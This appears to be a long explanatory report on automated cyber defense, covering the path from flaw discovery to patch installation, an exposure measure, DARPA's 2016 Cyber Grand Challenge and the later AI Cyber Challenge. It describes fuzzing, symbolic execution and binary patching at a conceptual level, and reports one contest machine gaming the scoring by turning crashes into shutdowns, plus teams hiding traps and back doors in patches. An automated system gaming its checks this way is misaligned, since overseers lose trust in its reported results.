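# Automated Cyber Defense as an Early Test of Machine-Speed Protective AI

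## The steps from a software flaw to a protected machine

Automated cyber defense uses machines to find and repair software vulnerabilities with little or no human help. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its owner forbids, such as run a stranger's commands or reveal private files. An exploit is an input or program that successfully takes advantage of a vulnerability. For decades, experts searched for vulnerabilities largely by hand. In 2016, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a tournament between fully automatic systems, and by 2026 language models were finding tens of thousands of suspected flaws.

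Even after someone finds a flaw in a program, each computer running it stays open to attack until it gets a corrected version. A popular program can run on millions of computers, so automated defense systems should be judged by whether they can get a flaw repaired on every affected machine before attackers exploit the flaw.

### One overflow, from discovery to installation

NGINX is the most widely used web server, a program that sends web pages to browsers. In 2008 a change to its code introduced a buffer overflow. A buffer is memory that a program sets aside for data of a certain length, and it overflows when the program writes more data than fits. The excess overwrites whatever is stored next to the buffer. An attacker who controls the excess can crash the program or, with more work, take control of the machine. Under certain settings, NGINX reserved enough memory for part of a web address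 at its original length, then copied in a longer version with some characters written as three-byte codes.

The security company depthfirst found the flaw on 18 April 2026. According to its write-up, *NGINX Rift*, the company's automated system scanned the NGINX source code for six hours and listed five memory errors, including the overflow.

Before language models, the main way for a machine to discover such errors was fuzzing, which is still widely used. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) describes it as running a program repeatedly on generated inputs, some of them malformed. A fuzzer might take a valid image file, change a few bytes, feed the result to an image viewer and repeat this many thousands of times. Many fuzzers also record which parts of the program each input reaches, and keep the inputs that reach new parts to modify further. Fuzzing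 a large program usually requires a harness, a small program that feeds the test inputs to one part of it. CNCF's *Fuzzing Handbook* compares writing a harness to writing an ordinary software test. The handbook also credits OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects, with finding more than 36,000 bugs across 1,000 projects by August 2023. Fuzzing also misses bugs. Developers constantly fuzz and review the encryption library OpenSSL, yet the security company AISLE reports in *OpenSSL Stack Overflow* that its own automated analyzer found all 12 of the vulnerabilities in OpenSSL's January 2026 release, the oldest dating from 1998.

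A fuzzer detects failures, but a program that overflows a buffer may overwrite only a few unused bytes and keep running. Developers therefore fuzz a test version of the program built with a sanitizer, a tool that reports memory errors and other faults as they happen. Trail of Bits' *Understanding AddressSanitizer* (2024) gives an example in which a program tries to read a fifth character from a four-character buffer, and the sanitizer reports the type of fault and the memory address. *AddressSanitizer*, the paper that introduced this tool, puts the average slowdown at 73%, which is acceptable in testing but which few operators would accept on a busy server.

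After a flaw is discovered, someone has to prove it exists. *SoK*, a survey by Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) of what language models can do in vulnerability research, defines a proof of vulnerability as an input or procedure that shows the flaw is real. An input that sets off the sanitizer would qualify. Some findings are reported without such proof. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-BH289AV8 · c-blosc2* describes a suspected overflow in a data-compression library that the model found by static analysis (examining code without running it) and that nobody had yet reproduced. The recipient of such a report has to prove the flaw.

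The depthfirst system supplied a proof for each of its five findings, but the NGINX developers confirmed only four. Reported flaws therefore need triage, which means checking whether each one is real, new and serious. Triage took only three days here, from the report on 21 April to the confirmation on 24 April. An open-source project's maintainer, often a volunteer, decides which changes enter the project. The wait before the maintainer learns of a flaw can be longer than the repair takes. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-19SGCVZZ · alembic* (2026), on an overflow in a computer-graphics library, records that the company logged the flaw on 29 March and told the maintainer on 7 May, and that the patch came out that same day.

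Someone who finds a flaw usually reports it through coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maintainer privately and delaying publication, by custom for about 90 days, to allow time for a fix. Some finders are now shortening the delay. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a delay of 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others, for flaws the company reports from 1 January 2027. Maintainers who are making progress can get extensions. Once a patch exists, Anthropic generally holds back full technical details for another 30 days to give users time to install it.

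A vulnerability that becomes public usually gets a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The NGINX overflow is CVE-2026-42945, with a severity score of 9.2 out of 10. Lbath and colleagues count 89,749 new entries from January to October 2026, more than twice the 39,638 in the same months of 2025.

A patch is a code change meant to remove a vulnerability without breaking the rest of the program, but developers do not always manage this. In one study that Lbath and colleagues cite, about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the vulnerability. The warning published with a fix can also be incomplete. OpenSSL released a fix for a stack overflow on 27 January 2026, and two weeks later an outside engineer reported that a second kind of message could trigger the same flaw. Mraz (2026) widened the description to include it in *OpenSSL Security Advisory (updated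 text for CVE-2025-15467)*. Anyone who had decided from the first version that the flaw did not affect them had reason to check again.

F5, the company behind NGINX, released its patches on 13 May, 25 days after discovery. The flaw also affected eight other products in the NGINX family. Whoever ran each server then had to install the patch. In large organizations, installation is often the slowest step. A patch for client software, the kind that runs on employees' computers, can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines, according to research that Lbath and colleagues cite. On Saturday 16 May, three days after the patches were released, Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck reported that attackers were exploiting the flaw, according to the Help Net Security article *Attackers are exploiting critical NGINX vulnerability (CVE-2026-42945)*.

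### Two races

Attackers and defenders can race each other twice over the same flaw.

The first race is a search. Both sides look for a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know of and so have not fixed, which security people call a zero-day. For the NGINX overflow this race lasted 18 years, and as far as anyone can tell the defenders won it: SecurityWeek's *Exploitation of Critical NGINX Vulnerability Begins* describes the attacks of that weekend in May as the first in the wild. (An attacker who had used the flaw quietly before then would have had no reason to say so.)

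The urgency of the first race depends on how often two parties find the same flaw. By one estimate in Lbath and colleagues, others rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. The 90-day custom relies on rediscovery being rare, since the flaw stays open while the maintainer works. Rediscovery may soon become more common. OpenSSL (2026) credits two separate finders with a single flaw in its handling of PKCS#12, a file format for keys and certificates. AISLE reported it on 11 September 2025, and a researcher at another company, Metadust, reported it 33 days later. One coincidence proves little, but if many people point similar models at the same code, more coincidences seem likely, and some of those people will be attackers.

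An attacker who finds a flaw before defenders do can exploit it for a long time. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) summarizes a 2012 study by Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş, which identified 18 zero-days in data from 11 million computers. Attacks using these flaws went on for an average of 312 days before the flaws became public. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times.

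That jump belongs to the second race, which begins at publication. A patch reveals the flaw, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what changed. The vulnerability is now an n-day, meaning it is publicly known, usually with a fix available, but still exploitable on machines whose owners have not updated them. Attackers try to build an exploit and use it before those owners update. With NGINX they did not have to study the patch, because depthfirst published its explanation and demonstration code on the day of the release.

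Statistics about attackers' speed often combine the two races. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts the mean time to exploit at an estimated −7 days, which would mean that exploitation starts, on average, a week before the patch. Such a mean combines zero-days, which contribute negative numbers, with n-days, which contribute positive ones. It can fall because attackers win the first race more often or because they run the second one faster, and readers can't tell which from the mean alone. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy separate their negative and positive results for this reason.

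### Measuring exposure

One simple measure covers both races. Start a clock at some fixed moment, such as the day a defender begins to look for the flaw. Let *D* be the time until a particular machine has protection, and *A* the time until attackers have a working exploit. Then, for that machine,

exposure = max(0, *D* − *A*)

A machine's exposure is the time from when an exploit exists to when the machine gets its fix, or zero if the fix comes first. Exposure across the ecosystem is the average over all machines that run the software. For NGINX, demonstration code was public on day 25, counting from 18 April. A server updated that day had an exposure of about zero, while one updated 30 days later had an exposure of 30 days, or 27 counting from the first reported attacks.

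The idea has precedents. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy describe a 2015 framework that measures "time of exposure" from the release of a fix to its installation, regardless of what attackers are doing. *On the Desirability of Possible Histories*, from CERT/CC, a long-established center for coordinating disclosure, includes attacks among the events whose possible orders it ranks. Among the best orders are those in which the fix reaches machines before attacks occur. Subtracting *A* from *D* expresses the order of those two events as a number of days.

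In an invented example, finding a flaw takes 1 day, fixing it takes 14 and installing the fix takes 30, so *D* is 45 days. If an automated system cuts the fixing to an hour, *D* falls only to about 31 days, because installation still takes 30 days.

How much the quicker fix reduces exposure depends on how the attacker learns of the flaw. If the attacker finds it independently and has an exploit on day 10, the quicker fix cuts exposure from 35 days to about 21. If the attacker works from the published patch and needs 5 days to build an exploit, releasing the patch two weeks sooner also brings the exploit two weeks sooner, so the machine is exposed for 25 days either way.

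| Invented case | *D* | Exposure if attackers have their own exploit on day 10 | Exposure if attackers need 5 days after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix in 14 days, install in 30 | 45 days | 35 days | 25 days |
| Fix in an hour, install in 30 days | about 31 days | about 21 days | 25 days |
| Fix in 14 days, install in 3 | 18 days | 8 days | 0 |

Calculating exposure from the average installation time can understate it, because exposure cannot go below zero, so machines updated early don't offset those updated late. If half the machines in the first case install the fix after 1 day and the other half after 59, the mean is still 30 days. But with an exploit on day 20, the early half has no exposure and the late half has 54 days, so the average exposure is 27 days instead of 25. The measure also gives a hospital's server the same weight as a hobbyist's, and it records opportunity for attack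 rather than damage.

Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, reached a similar result using parameters from real data. For each day after disclosure, they multiplied the share of machines still unpatched by the probability that an exploit existed. Summed over all days, that product is the average exposure, provided the two are independent. They assumed that half of all machines get a patch within about 100 days. The exploitable share peaked at 41% after 55 days and was still 8.5% after a year. Removing the delay in writing patches had only a small effect. Making installation five times faster helped more, and it greatly shortened exposure even when exploits appeared instantly. If anything, the model overstates the benefit of writing patches faster, because it covers only the 22% of vulnerabilities whose patch came after disclosure, and the rest had no such delay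 to remove.

*D* and *A* are harder to measure in practice than to model. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation and found a dated patch for only 590. Most of their exploitation dates are the day a catalogue listed the flaw, which may be well after the attacks began. Organizations generally don't publish the dates they install fixes. Researchers therefore have to estimate exposure across the ecosystem from partial records, and most published figures cover one or two steps of the chain.

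Even so, the records are good enough to interest people who hope for protective AI, meaning fast automated defenses against fast technological threats. Some of them propose "active shields", standing defenses that would neutralize dangerous technology as quickly as it appears. In software, attack and defense are both fast, engineers can automate both, and anyone can count the results. *CGC*, DARPA's page on its 2016 tournament, describes the aim as defending against attacks as quickly as they occur, using machines that patch flaws within seconds instead of the months people usually took.

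Speeding up attack and defense equally could still change how secure machines are. By the measure above, halving both *D* and *A* halves the exposure to any one flaw. But the same defenders have to handle many flaws. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal and Etcibasi, 2026) models vulnerabilities that wait in a queue for limited patching capacity while attackers gather around each one. In this model, speeding up both sides in the same proportion can move the bottleneck to a different part of the defense, after which the expected number of exploits grows without limit.

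## The Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016 and the years after it

DARPA announced the Cyber Grand Challenge in October 2013 as the first tournament for fully automatic network defense, according to *The Cyber Grand Challenge* (Musca, 2016). To show why such systems were needed, DARPA (2016) pointed to Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let strangers read parts of a server's memory. The flaw went undiscovered for nearly two and a half years and left about half a million secure servers open to theft. The agency wanted machines that could find a flaw in an unfamiliar program, prove it was real and repair it, with no human involved. The organizers called these machines cyber reasoning systems.

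More than 100 teams entered. In June 2015, 28 of them took part in a qualifying event, and seven went on to the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. The top three prizes were $2 million, $1 million and $750,000.

The final was a game of capture the flag, which human hackers had played for years. Each team defends a computer, and all the computers run the same flawed programs. A team that finds a flaw can patch its own copy and use the flaw to steal secret data, the "flag", from the others. In DARPA's version, no human could intervene once the game began.

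The organizers wrote the programs for the contest and put at least one vulnerability in each. Contestants received only the binary, the compiled form that a processor runs, without the source code that programmers write. The binaries ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA built for the contest. Programs use system calls to request services from an operating system, such as sending data over a network. DECREE had seven system calls, compared with more than 300 in Linux, and it could not store files.

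This simplicity mattered because many analysis tools simulate a program and need a model of what each system call does. In *Mechanical Phish*, Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues (2018) describe writing such models as one of the biggest engineering problems in building a cyber reasoning system. Their team, Shellphish, was a group of hackers around a security lab at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In the team's own account, *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017), many members name DECREE as the main thing that made the contest possible with the technology of the day.

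### Finding flaws by algebra

All seven finalists used fuzzing, and Team Shellphish reports that all of them used the same free fuzzer, American Fuzzy Lop (AFL). But fuzzers work poorly when a program checks for one exact value. Suppose a program reads a number *x* and runs faulty code only if 3*x* + 5 equals 3,703,703. If *x* can take any of about 4.3 billion values, a fuzzer that guesses at random will usually need billions of tries to reach the fault.

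Symbolic execution gets there by solving an equation. The tool runs the program with *x* left as an unknown. After the multiplication and the addition, it holds the expression 3*x* + 5 instead of a number. At the check the program can go two ways, so the tool writes down the condition for each:

- 3*x* + 5 = 3,703,703 leads to the faulty code
- 3*x* + 5 ≠ 3,703,703 leads past it

It gives the first condition to a constraint solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of equations, and gets back *x* = 1,234,566. That input reaches the fault on the first try.

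The method struggles when there are too many routes through a program. Musca takes an example from papers by the founders of ForAllSecure, the company behind the machine called Mayhem. A short program reads 100 characters, counts how many are the letter b, and fails only if the count is exactly 75. Each character can send the program one of two ways, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ routes, or about 10³⁰, far too many to follow one by one. The founders folded both outcomes of each check into one formula. The count becomes a sum of 100 terms, each 0 or 1, and the solver looks for values that add up to 75. These formulas become unwieldy for a whole program, so the tool builds them only for the parts where the routes multiply.

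Shellphish's machine, Mechanical Phish, dealt with the same problem by using its fuzzer, AFL, to select the paths to explore. The symbolic tool retraced only the inputs that AFL had kept for reaching new code, looked for branches that no input had yet taken, and solved for an input that would take one. AFL then mutated the new input further. The security company Trail of Bits built a similar loop for its entry. In its logs, a typical crash began with recorded network traffic, which went to the fuzzer, then to a symbolic tool, then back to the fuzzer.

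Brumley (2018), who runs ForAllSecure, says in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that fuzzing uncovered 67% of the bugs Mayhem found and symbolic execution 33%. The fuzzer would have found fewer bugs on its own, since the symbolic tool often led it to the code containing the bug.

A crash alone scored no points in the final. The machine also had to show that an attacker could exploit it, either by taking control of the processor's instruction pointer (which holds the address of the next instruction) and one other register, or by making the program reveal four bytes from a page of secret data. Mechanical Phish found exploitable crashes in more than 40 programs but produced only 15 exploits, partly because a stray line of code disabled part of its exploit generator.

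### Repairing programs without source code

A machine had to rewrite a program's binary to patch it, and Team Shellphish describes two ways of doing so. A detour replaces an instruction with a jump to new code elsewhere in the file, which runs a check and jumps back. Reassembly turns the entire binary back into assembly language, the readable form of processor instructions, then inserts the new code in place and rebuilds the program. Detours broke slightly fewer programs, but reassembled programs ran faster.

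The new code could be a targeted patch for one known flaw or a generic defense that makes a whole class of flaws harder to exploit. One generic defense in Mechanical Phish protected return addresses. When a function starts, the program stores the address to return to afterward, and an attacker can use a buffer overflow to replace it. Mechanical Phish added instructions that scrambled each stored address with a random number and unscrambled it before use. An attacker's address was never scrambled, so unscrambling it produces nonsense, and the program normally crashes instead of running the attacker's code.

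A generic defense leaves flaws such as an overflow in the program. It protects against flaws nobody has found, but it adds work every time the protected code runs. Shellphish relied on generic defenses because it lacked the people to finish its targeted patches. Mayhem used both generic defenses and targeted patches, hardening the binary and adding safety checks where it had found a bug. It also replayed inputs it had generated earlier to see whether the program still behaved as before.

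The organizers penalized slow programs partly to encourage targeted patches. In *House Rules*, the organizers' account of the scoring, Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018) admit that this did not work as planned. The contest programs were so small that even a modest patch could appear to add a lot of overhead. To allow for this, the organizers padded every binary with a PDF document and a calculation over the PDF's contents, neither of which the program needed. Teams found that their machines could delete both and use the freed overhead for generic defenses.

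The qualifying event on 3 June 2015 had already shown that the speed of patched programs mattered a great deal. The machines had 24 hours to find and patch flaws in 131 programs. Together they found flaws in more than 99, according to *What is Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) by Legitimate Business Syndicate, which then organized the main human contest. Trail of Bits' machine found flaws in 65 programs, the second-highest count, and patched 94. It still finished ninth and missed the final, as the company explains in *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015).

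The qualifying score for each program was the product of three numbers, so a low value for any one of them pulled down the whole score. A patched program could run up to 10% slower without penalty, but at 100% slower it scored zero. Trail of Bits' patched programs needed a median of 76% more processor time. DARPA kept its measuring tools secret, so the company's engineers had to build their own, which measured an increase of only 33%. The engineers had also concentrated on saving memory at the expense of speed. By their measurements the machine had scored 106 points and come second, but its official score was 21.36. Of the 94 rewritten programs, 56 still did everything the originals did, 30 had lost some functions and 8 did not work at all.

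Shellphish, which had built its first machine in two and a half weeks, crashed only 42 programs and protected 49. Its patches ran fast, and it qualified.

At least one team that qualified used a simpler defense. Wherever its machine found a crash, it replaced the crashing instruction with one that shut the program down in an orderly way. Team Shellphish discovered this when they studied the published patches. The rules counted only crashes as failures, so the shutdowns earned defense points, even though the program stopped working for its user either way.

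### Why a patch could lose points

The final ran for a little over nine hours and 96 rounds, according to Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. (Many accounts say 95, probably because the numbering began at zero.) In each round a machine scored points for every program it was defending:

score = 100 × availability × security × attack

Availability, scored from 0 to 1, measured whether the program still worked and how fast it ran. The first 5% of slowdown or extra memory carried no penalty. Security was 2 if no rival exploited the program in that round and 1 if any rival did. Attack was 1 + *n*/6, where *n* is the number of the six rivals whose copy the machine exploited. A program could therefore earn at most 400 points in a round. A machine that did nothing earned 200 points for a program that no rival exploited and 100 for one that a rival did.

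Installing a patch took the program out of service for a round, which scored zero. The organizers wanted to imitate the real world, where downtime is expensive. A contest program stayed in play for at least ten rounds. In a hypothetical ten-round case, a program patched in the first round and earning no points for attack could score in at most nine rounds.

| Invented case, ten rounds | No patch | Patch with no loss of availability | Patch that lowers availability to 0.95 |
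|---|---|---|---|
| No rival exploits the program | 2,000 | 1,800 | 1,710 |
| A rival exploits it in every round | 1,000 | 1,800 | 1,710 |

Patching a program was worthwhile only if an attack was likely enough. In this example, the chance of attack has to be above 20% for the perfect patch and above 29% for the slower one. Price and colleagues report that in the real final, the machines exploited only 20 of the 82 programs, or 24%, and most of those attacks did not last from the first round to the last. Based on the round-by-round data in *The Only Winning Move* (fuzyll, 2016), the chance that some machine was successfully exploiting a given program in a given round was about 18%.

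Shellphish had expected rivals to exploit about 70% of the programs, roughly the share that teams had crashed in the qualifier, so its machine made patches for 78 of the 82 programs. It had to withdraw 17 of the patches, 10 because the patched program no longer worked and 7 because it ran too slowly. In round 39 it patched one more program, and the measured speed of all its other patched programs dropped, apparently because of a fault in how the contest measured them. The machine then withdrew every patch, and its score fell from 2,792 points in that round to 1,048 in the next.

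Team Shellphish later calculated what Mechanical Phish would have scored with other strategies. Downtime alone had lost it about 17,000 points. With no patches at all, it would have scored 267,065 instead of 254,452 and come second instead of third. If it had patched each program only after launching its own attack on it, on the theory that rivals would copy the attack, it would have scored 271,506 and won. These scores are reconstructions, and the other machines might have played differently against a different opponent. But *A League of Extraordinary Machines* (Davidson, 2017), by a member of the team behind the second-placed machine, Xandra, reports a similar pattern across the competition. Five of the seven machines lost more points by defending programs that nobody exploited than they gained by defending programs that somebody did.

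Patching also carried a risk, because every machine could download its rivals' patched binaries and a bad patch would show them where to attack. The organizers intended this as a test. Price and colleagues found no evidence that any machine exploited a flaw that a rival's patch had introduced by accident. Shellphish did not dare to run its heavier analysis on other teams' patches, because they could contain traps. Shellphish set traps in its own patches, including one that made a common emulator hang forever when it tried to compute the square root of a malformed number. This broke some of the live graphics that DARPA was showing the audience. Another team planted a fake buffer overflow that was easy to find but impossible to reach on the contest's hardware, and several rivals wasted attacks on it. Several teams also hid back doors in their patches in case a rival installed a copy, though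 no rival did.

Human attackers regularly build attacks from patches, but the contest machines did not do this with their rivals' patches. Each machine had only six opponents and a few hours, so it could not have gained much by doing so.

### Mayhem's win, and its last place

Mayhem won, and its team had expected it to lose.

| Machine (team) | Score | Rank in security | Rank in attack | Rank in availability | Net points from defending |
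|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem (ForAllSecure) | 270,042 | 6 | 6 | 1 | +8,372 |
| Xandra (TECHx) | 262,036 | 1 | 4 | 2 | +1,630 |
| Mechanical Phish (Shellphish) | 254,452 | 2 | 1 | 5 | −12,146 |
| Rubeus (Deep Red) | 251,759 | 3 | 3 | 4 | −10,429 |
| Galactica (CodeJitsu) | 247,534 | 4 | 2 | 6 | −17,197 |
| Jima (CSDS) | 246,437 | 7 | 7 | 3 | −10,659 |
| Crspy (Disekt) | 236,248 | 5 | 5 | 7 | −24,690 |

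The scores come from Team Shellphish, and the ranks and last column come from Davidson. The best attacker finished third, and the best defender finished second. The two machines that did the most to keep their programs running finished first and second.

In the first half Mayhem was also strong in attack. It exploited 10 programs by round 49, more than any other machine. In Vamosi's *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*, team members recall that they then noticed Mayhem had sent no network traffic for a round. This should have been impossible, because it sent decoy attacks even when it had no real ones. They asked DARPA to let them restart it. The organizers checked their own equipment, found no fault and refused, since the rules required full autonomy. The team never established the cause, but Mayhem seemed to be receiving data faster than it could process it. By round 60, for instance,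 it was submitting work for round 58, which the contest's server rejected.

A team member identified only as Ned thought the fault appeared only after hours of play. The team had never run a game that long, and DARPA's practice sessions lasted about 30 minutes, or five rounds. Ned pointed out that in ordinary use, engineers would have diagnosed and corrected such a problem.

Mayhem lost surprisingly few points from the failure. A machine that submits nothing leaves its programs unpatched, so they run at full speed with no downtime, and by then few attacks were succeeding. From round 71 to round 94, Mayhem scored exactly what fuzyll calculates for a machine that did nothing. Such a machine would have scored about 258,500 points over the whole final and taken third place, ahead of five of the seven finalists. fuzyll cautions that some attacks may have failed only because every rival had already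 patched, and that those attacks would have succeeded against an idle machine. Team Shellphish reached a similar figure, 255,678, but doubt that teams held back many attacks because of patches, since Mayhem had patched only 10 programs.

The organizers of the DEF CON hacking conference then invited Mayhem into their own capture-the-flag contest, which ran over the following days and had previously been for humans only. Mayhem finished last of 15 teams, as Mike Walker, who ran the challenge for DARPA, had predicted. It scored 72,047 points. The team just above it had 73,368, and the winners, a Carnegie Mellon team called PPP, had 113,555.

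Brumley, also PPP's faculty mentor, stresses that Mayhem was ahead of some human teams for two of the three days. In one case PPP suspected a line of code but could not work out how to exploit it, and Mayhem could. But the close scores are weaker evidence than they look, because even an idle team collects points under the scoring used. According to Musca, the organizers adopted that scoring from the machine contest, and held that year's contest on DECREE, so that Mayhem could take part. The humans won despite playing in an environment built for machines.

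### What the contest left out

On the evening of the final, Walker said that the challenge had given "clear proof of principle" that scalable cyber defense at machine speed was possible (DARPA, *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge*, 2016). He compared the challenge's limited achievement to the Wright brothers' short first flight.

The claim holds for the repair of a single small program. The organizers had recreated some famous vulnerabilities, including Heartbleed and the flaw behind the Slammer worm of 2003, and Davidson reports that machines identified and patched such flaws in under five minutes. According to TechBeacon, Xandra found a bug unknown to the designers, and only Mechanical Phish discovered a notoriously intricate one modeled on the mail program Sendmail. Before the contest, no machine had gone from an unfamiliar binary to a running patch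 without human help.

The final provides much less evidence of how well the machines defended themselves. In the qualifier, the organizers had tested every patched program against their own exploits for the flaws they had planted. They dropped this test in the final because they expected the programs to change from round to round, so only an attack by a rival could lower a security score. Rivals exploited a quarter of the programs. For the rest, the scores don't show whether a machine had repaired the program or nobody knew how to attack it. Xandra's record has the same limit. A rival got past its defenses only once, but the rivals were other prototypes. Price and colleagues concede that keeping their own exploits in the final would have demonstrated the patching better.

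The contest programs were also easier to repair than most real ones. Each program's author had supplied a generator for thousands of tests and a way to check every answer, so the contest could automatically test whether a patched program still did its job. Few real projects have tests that thorough, so someone has to judge whether a patch is acceptable. Every contest program also contained a vulnerability, so the machines never had to determine that a program had none. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues compare the machines to the early self-driving cars that DARPA had raced through a desert, which would have done badly in a city.

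The contest left out the steps that take longest in practice. No maintainer had to read a report and accept a change. Each machine ran the only computer that needed its patches, so it could install them in minutes. Real networks are far less orderly. Brookings' *Cyber Grand Challenge contrasts today's cybersecurity risks* describes companies that forbid even routine network scans for fear of crashing an old server whose purpose nobody is sure of. Those companies would not have welcomed a system that automatically rewrote the server's software. The contest's scoring reflected some of this reluctance by penalizing patching, but a real company may lose a day's business to a failed patch, rather than 200 points.

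### Better at finding than at fixing, 2016 to 2023

After the contest, the finalists' technology went mostly into finding bugs. Shellphish published the code for its whole machine. *The Past, Present, and Future of Cyberdyne* (Goodman and Dinaburg, 2018) describes how Trail of Bits' system went on to work in commercial code audits. DARPA moved away from full autonomy. Its next program in the field, CHESS, announced in 2018, paired computers with human experts, according to OODA Loop's *Human AI Augmentation Is the Future of Cyberdefense* (2018).

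ForAllSecure turned Mayhem into a product. Simonite's *This Bot Hunts Software Bugs for the Pentagon* reports that David Haynes, an engineer at the internet company Cloudflare, gave Mayhem some image-resizing software and a few sample photographs. Mayhem altered the photographs until one crashed the software and exposed a bug that nobody had noticed. The US Army, Navy and Air Force also used Mayhem, and the Pentagon gave ForAllSecure a $45 million contract to look for bugs in military software. SoS-VO's summary of the story, which has the same title, lists flaws that Mayhem found in the control software of a passenger plane and in OpenWRT, which runs on millions of networking devices. In the summary, Brumley describes Mayhem as an assistant that makes human experts more productive.

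An experiment that Brumley recounts shows how cheap it had become to find bugs. Carnegie Mellon researchers ran Mayhem on 37,391 programs from Debian, a version of Linux, for about five minutes each. It produced 2.6 million crashes, which were traced to 13,875 distinct bugs, at 28 cents per bug. For 250 of those bugs, it also produced an exploit that gave an attacker a command line on the computer, at $21 each. These prices don't include repairs. If a maintainer needed just one hour to understand and fix each bug, fixing them all would take almost seven years of full-time work.

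In December 2016, four months after the final, Google started OSS-Fuzz, which applied the same kind of automation to open-source software on a much larger scale. Participating projects supply harnesses for their code, and Google's computers fuzz the current version around the clock. When an input causes a failure, the service reports it privately to the maintainers. After they change the code, it reruns the input to check whether the failure is gone.

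OSS-Fuzz helped defenders find flaws before attackers did. A bug that a fuzzer catches within days of entering the code may never reach a released version, in which case users have no patch to install. But OSS-Fuzz tests only the code that a harness reaches, and it detects mainly crashes and the memory errors that a sanitizer can report. It can miss a flaw that lets a user open someone else's account without a password, because that flaw does not crash the program. People also still wrote nearly every fix in these years.

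Facebook tried to automate that step as well. In 2018 it announced SapFix, which worked with Sapienz, a tool that tested the company's phone apps by trying sequences of taps and other actions. When Sapienz found a crash, SapFix generated several possible fixes. It could undo the recent change that had caused the crash, apply a template such as a check for a missing value, or make small edits to the code until the crash disappeared. It then ran the tests again and sent a fix that passed to an engineer, who decided whether to accept it.

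SapFix had advantages that few other projects had. Facebook owned the code and the tests, employed the engineer who knew the change best, and controlled the release of the app. Even so, the company had a human decide whether to accept each patch, because a patch can pass every test and still be wrong. A patch that skips the crashing line, for example, will often stop the crash but also remove the function that line served, much like the orderly shutdowns in DARPA's qualifier. Tools of this generation worked from templates, equations and trial and error. They had no general way to infer a programmer's intent from the code, comments and documentation, so they could replace the reviewer only for the simplest repairs.

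Faster fuzzing alone therefore could not close the gap between discovery and protection. In the invented example of a machine that waits 45 days for protection, instant discovery would save one day. Companies also had to want to fix what the tools found. Musca noted in 2016 that firms slow to release patches for flaws they already knew about had little reason to invest in machines that would find more. By 2023, when DARPA announced a second contest, this time on real open-source software, language models had begun to read and write code well enough to attempt the repairs.

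## The AI Cyber Challenge, 2023 to 2025: rules and machines

The AI Cyber Challenge was a two-year contest between automatic systems that find and repair vulnerabilities in widely used open-source software. DARPA ran it with ARPA-H, a US government agency for health research, and offered $29.5 million in prizes. Of the 42 teams that entered, seven reached the final in the summer of 2025. Among the finalists, Shellphish had come third in DARPA's 2016 contest, Trail of Bits had failed to reach that contest's final, and Lacrosse entered an updated version of a system it had first built almost ten years earlier.

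The machines of 2016 had worked on small binaries written for the contest. The new systems received the full source code of real projects in C and Java, and they patched that source code in a form a maintainer can read. The organizers planted flaws in the projects, but flaws already present also counted. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), written by organizers and members of three finalist teams, explains that most of the planted flaws were new but modeled on old ones, so that a language model could not recall the answer from its training data.

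The organizers supplied the language models too. According to DARPA (2025), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave every finalist $50,000 in credits for development.

The systems no longer attacked one another. Each worked on its own copy of the code, and submitting a patch took nothing offline, so patching was no longer the losing move it had been in 2016. The standard of proof was also lower. A system needed only an input that reliably caused a crash, without having to show, as in 2016, that an attacker could exploit it.

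### The semifinal and its two faults

The August 2024 semifinal used five projects: the Linux kernel, the NGINX web server, the SQLite database, Jenkins (which builds and tests other software) and Apache Tika (which extracts text from documents). DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) allotted each system three 64-core machines and no internet access except to reach approved language models. Teams could not bring their own models. To score for a flaw, a system had to submit an input that triggered it, identify the code change that introduced it, and name the sanitizer that would report it.

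DARPA (2024) tested nearly 40 systems. Together they found 22 of the planted flaws and patched 15 (11 in C projects and 4 in Java projects). They found flaws in all five projects and patched at least one flaw in each of four projects. They also found one real bug in SQLite, which was reported to its developers. The totals count a flaw as found if any system found it, so each individual system may have found far fewer than 22.

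Zhang and colleagues describe two faults in the semifinal that the organizers corrected for the final. First, a system could submit a patch only for a flaw it had proved itself, so a system good at repair but poor at discovery had little to repair. The final dropped this condition and tested every patch against all the teams' proofs. Second, each project came with its own setup, and adapting a system to each one took a lot of engineering. For the final, the organizers took their projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service, where every project has harnesses and build instructions in a standard form. A finished system could then, in principle, run on any of the hundreds of other projects in the service.

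### Four tasks from a developer's week

The final imitated events that occur in any active software project.

- **Scanning a whole project.** When developers prepare a release, the system searches all the code for flaws. This covered 16 of the 48 scored challenges, and the system had 12 hours for each.
- **Scanning one change.** When someone adds new code, the system looks for flaws that the change has introduced or exposed. There were 32 of these, with 6 hours for each. The flaw could lie in old code: a changed setting might switch on a faulty function that had never run before.
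- **Judging a warning.** Static-analysis tools raise many false alarms. The organizers sent out 13 warnings, 8 true and 5 false, and the system had to say which were which.
- **Linking findings.** The system could group a proof, a patch and a warning that concerned the same flaw into one report.

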